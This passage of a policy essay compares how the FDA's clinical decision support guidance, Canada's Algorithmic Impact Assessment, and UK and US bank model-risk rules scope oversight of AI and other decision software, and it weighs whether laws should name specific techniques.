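The agency also doesn't consider software for urgent decisions to meet the fourth condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review anything. It adds that people rely too heavily on automated suggestions, especially in urgent situations. A rule that raises an alarm for sepsis is therefore a device, even if it is readable. The 2022 guidance had treated urgency under the third condition, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The law firm finds the overall approach to urgent decisions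 unchanged, and notes that the agency still hasn't explained when a decision is "time critical".

Covington also describes the guidance as silent on AI. In its discussion of the fourth condition, the guidance lists "AI/ML techniques" only as one of several methods a supplier might have to summarise. Wireless-Life Sciences Alliance's *FDA CDS Guidance* (2026) interprets this as deliberate and concludes that the same test applies to rules engines, statistical models and generative AI.

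The test is weak because it depends on what a doctor could check, whether or not the doctor does. The apartment-price experiments suggest that people who can see how a model works may still miss its mistakes. A busy doctor may also accept an alert without opening the source. The exemption can therefore free a checker from FDA oversight because doctors could review its alerts, even if they seldom do.

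### Canada's questionnaire

Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they automate decisions about people. The requirement covers "any system, tool or statistical model" that makes or supports such a decision (Government of Canada, 2025). The benefits formula, which the EU's AI Act does not cover, would need an assessment in Canada.

The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* dates from May 2026. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. A project that scores up to 25% of those points is Level I, up to 50% Level II, up to 75% Level III, and anything higher Level IV. Higher levels have stricter requirements, including for peer review and human involvement.

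Explainability has only a small direct effect on the score. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) includes a question about whether the algorithm will be difficult to interpret or explain. It is one of nine questions about the algorithm, which together are worth 15 points, or 9% of the total. Others cover trade secrets, continued learning and the use of protected characteristics, so explainability accounts for less than 9%.

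The question groups on the decision and its impact are worth 8 and 52 points, together 36% of the total. Most of these points concern effects, such as whether a decision is reversible, how long its consequences last and what it does to people's health, income and rights. A few questions in the impact group cover how the department automates and tests.

Consider three benefits projects. One uses handwritten rules to decide claims, another uses a neural network to decide the same claims, and the third uses a neural network only to sort incoming letters. The maximum scores are real, but the projects' scores are invented:

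| Group of questions | Maximum | Rules decide claims | Network decides claims | Network sorts letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| System | 17 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Decision | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Impact | 52 | 38 | 38 | 8 |
| Data | 55 | 25 | 33 | 33 |
| Total | 169 | 87 (51%) | 105 (62%) | 75 (44%) |
| Level | | III | III | II |

The network gets more points than the rules for its algorithm and its data, because some questions concern bias in training data and the use of free text. This adds 18 points but doesn't change the level. Using the network for letters instead of claims removes 30 points and lowers the level.

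Safeguards can lower a project's level. A separate set of 41 questions about consultation, data quality, fairness and privacy is worth 77 points. If a department earns at least 62 of these (80%), the tool takes 15% off the project's risk score. The handwritten rules would then have 74 points (44%) and fall to Level II, while the network that decides claims would have 89 (53%) and stay at Level III. So technique can decide the level when a project is near a boundary.

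A machine-learning system can score low on a government impact assessment. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a machine-learning project to manage the employment insurance workload. The project scored 30 points under an older version of the questionnaire and was placed at Level I, which required no peer review or public notice.

The tool has the weaknesses of any sum of weighted grades, and its instruction to choose the lowest-scoring option when a department doesn't know the answer to a question makes them worse. A department that understands its system poorly may therefore get a lower risk level than one that has investigated and found problems. The World Privacy Forum (2024), an American research group, cautions that such scores can themselves create risk if people make errors or misread them, especially without good guidance.

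### How bank supervisors sort models

Banks have used statistical models for lending and trading for decades, and their supervisors ask them to put more effort into checking the models that matter most. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, set out its expectations in a 2023 supervisory statement on model risk. The statement took effect in May 2024 and applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need.

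The PRA expects each bank to sort its models into tiers by materiality and complexity. Materiality is how much depends on the model, for instance the value of the loans it covers, the number of customers and its role in important decisions. Complexity includes data quality, the method and how the bank runs the model. For newer techniques, banks may also consider how interpretable and explainable a model is and whether bias could affect it. A model's tier guides how thoroughly and how often the bank tests it.

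Suppose a bank uses a logistic regression to approve mortgages for two million customers and an LLM to summarise staff meetings. The regression is far simpler, but a sensible bank would test it more thoroughly because an error could cost the bank billions and lead it to wrongly refuse mortgages to thousands of people. If the bank used the LLM to approve mortgages instead, both materiality and complexity would be high, and the LLM would need at least as much scrutiny as the regression.

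The PRA also deals with the gap that the EU's exclusion leaves. Some decision rules fall outside the PRA's definition of a model because they involve no estimation. If such rules are complex and materially affect business decisions, the PRA wants banks to consider applying the relevant parts of their model controls to them.

In the United States, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency had already taken a similar approach in their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, which tied the rigour of validation to the complexity and materiality of a bank's models. It defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn inputs into estimates, so a neural network and a regression could both qualify.

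This approach relies on the bank's own judgement, so a bank that wants to save money could understate a model's materiality, and the supervisor might find out only after a loss. Using two graded scales can also produce the reversals that Cox found in risk matrices.

### Should the law name techniques?

Supporters of technique-neutral law argue that lists of techniques go out of date in laws, as they do in standards. The EU's experience only partly supports this, because its 2021 list included deep learning and so would have covered ChatGPT. The system of tiers did need changing, because a model with so many possible uses could not be assigned a single one. A narrow list would have held up less well, and the computing threshold may also become outdated, although the Commission can adjust it without a new law.

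A stronger argument for neutral law is that it removes the incentive to relabel systems. Under the AI Act, a company could train a model, extract a few rules from it, have an employee approve them and claim that a person had defined them. To dispute the claim, regulators would have to find out where the rules came from. A Canadian department would gain little from doing this because it has to assess the system either way.

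When laws define their scope by technique, it is easier to know who has to comply. A developer can calculate whether a training run will exceed 10²⁵ operations, whereas a company that sells hospital software may have to guess whether the FDA will consider a decision time-critical. Small firms without lawyers benefit most from this certainty. The EU's definition of AI provides less of it because the definition depends on "inference" and the Commission declines to say in general which systems qualify.

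Such lines can also spare simple tools from paperwork. If an assessment takes 20 hours and an agency has 500 spreadsheets and five learned models, assessing everything takes 10,100 hours and assessing only the models takes 100. But while many of those spreadsheets probably track office supplies, one or two may be used to stop people's benefits. Canada limits the work by covering only systems that help make decisions about people, which would include a benefits spreadsheet but not one for office supplies.

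The strongest argument for singling out a technique in law applies to general-purpose models. A hospital that rents an LLM usually has only black-box access, so the developer has to run the most thorough tests, and should do so before thousands of customers build on the model. A law that applied only once a model was put to a high-risk use would cover the hospital first and the developer late or not at all.

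This argument supports duties for models with wide abilities, a narrower group than deep learning as a whole. But a threshold based on training compute can miss the kind of specialised biology model that Aguirre's tiers also underrate, because such a model might need far fewer than 10²⁵ operations to train and might not count as general-purpose.
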